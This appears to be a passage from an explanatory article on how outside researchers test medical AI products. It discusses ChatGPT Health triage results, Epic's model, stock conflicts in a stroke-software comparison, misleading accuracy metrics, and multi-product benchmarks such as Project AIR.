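Outside researchers often can't be sure which version of a product they tested. At Mount Sinai, Ramaswamy and colleagues ran their main test of ChatGPT Health from 9 to 11 January, then ran the textbook emergencies and most of the suicide cases on 27 January. They say OpenAI may have changed the model in between, so its perfect score on the textbook emergencies could partly reflect an update. Even when researchers report the date of each test, they need the developer to tell them what changed.

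Access also limits who can do the testing. The Michigan researchers could check Epic's model because their hospital used it and had both the scores and the patients' records. Even the company's own results can be hard to get. Wong, Currey and colleagues cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two people from the company as their source for Epic's figures on version 2.

### What outsiders have to gain

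Finding that a famous product fails can bring a university publicity as well as help its researchers' careers. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the press release for the ChatGPT Health study, mentions the 60 scenarios and 960 interactions, then says the tool under-triaged more than half of the emergencies. It doesn't say that this figure came from four vignettes. It also says about 40 million people a day were using "the tool", but that seems to be OpenAI's figure for health questions to ChatGPT as a whole, since few people had access to ChatGPT Health.

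The suicide alerts were unreliable, which is a serious problem. In the same release, Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, went further and called them "inverted relative to clinical risk", which the data don't clearly show. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses to patients who had active suicidal thoughts and had mentioned a method, and in 23 of 96 responses to those who had active thoughts but no method. All 23 came from a single case. The researchers told the reviewers that they had found no systematic link between the alerts and severity.

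Mount Sinai also develops its own AI tools, but the one it mentions in the release detects malnutrition in hospital patients and doesn't compete with ChatGPT Health. The NYU team that tested OpenEvidence had a more direct interest in the results because its hospital had its own chatbot. The Macquarie team declares no competing interests, though researchers can also gain recognition by correcting a famous paper.

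University researchers can also own part of a company whose product they test. Schlossman, Ro and colleagues (2022), in *Head-to-head comparison of commercial artificial intelligence solutions*, compared two products that look for blocked arteries in brain scans of possible stroke patients. All the authors worked at the University of California, Irvine. One of them, Peter Chang, had also co-founded and owned stock in Avicenna.ai, which makes one of the products, CINA. Another, Daniel Chow, also declared stock, though the wording ("had owns stock") leaves it unclear whether he still held it. Both men worked on the data analysis and had co-written CINA's earlier validation study, so the comparison isn't independent of Avicenna.ai.

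| | RAPID | CINA |
|---|---|---|
| Blockages found in earlier validation | 97% | 98% |
| Blockages found at Irvine | 26 of 29 (90%) | 22 of 29 (76%) |
| False alarms at Irvine | 32 of 224 | 4 of 224 |

Despite the stock, the authors report a poor result for CINA, which missed more blockages than RAPID and did much worse than in its own validation. Chance is unlikely to explain all of CINA's drop, although it could explain RAPID's. But the authors also report in the abstract that CINA had the higher accuracy, at 96% compared with 86%. Because most patients had no blockage, that measure favors software that rarely raises an alarm. Software that never raised an alarm would have been right in 89% of cases and missed every blockage.

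### Testing several products on the same cases

Outside tests are more informative when they cover several competing products. In the Netherlands, Radboud University Medical Center's Project AIR does this for radiology software, using images that the companies haven't seen. The test of 12 tuberculosis products had a similar design. If every product does badly on a case, the case may be unusually hard or the answer key may be wrong, but if only one does badly, that product is more likely to be at fault. For example, most models failed to choose the emergency room in the asthma vignette without test results, but only ChatGPT Health failed to choose it in the one with test results.

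Testing several products makes it harder for researchers to get attention just by finding fault with a famous one. Their choice of cases could still favour one company, so it helps to take cases from several hospitals. Epic's second model scored 0.82 at one health system and 0.92 at another, a bigger gap than many buyers would find between two rival products. If the maker of a weak product refuses to take part, the product will be missing from the results, so the organisers should publish which companies declined.

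Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend testing chatbots with scripted conversations. Researchers would write the patient's answers in advance, so that a chatbot could ask about blood sugar, for example, before giving advice. Every chatbot could get the same information, but only by asking for it. This would answer OpenAI's objection without needing its users' conversations, and researchers could repeat the test after each update. The scripts would still leave out the confused or incomplete answers that real patients give, so researchers would also need some tests with real people.
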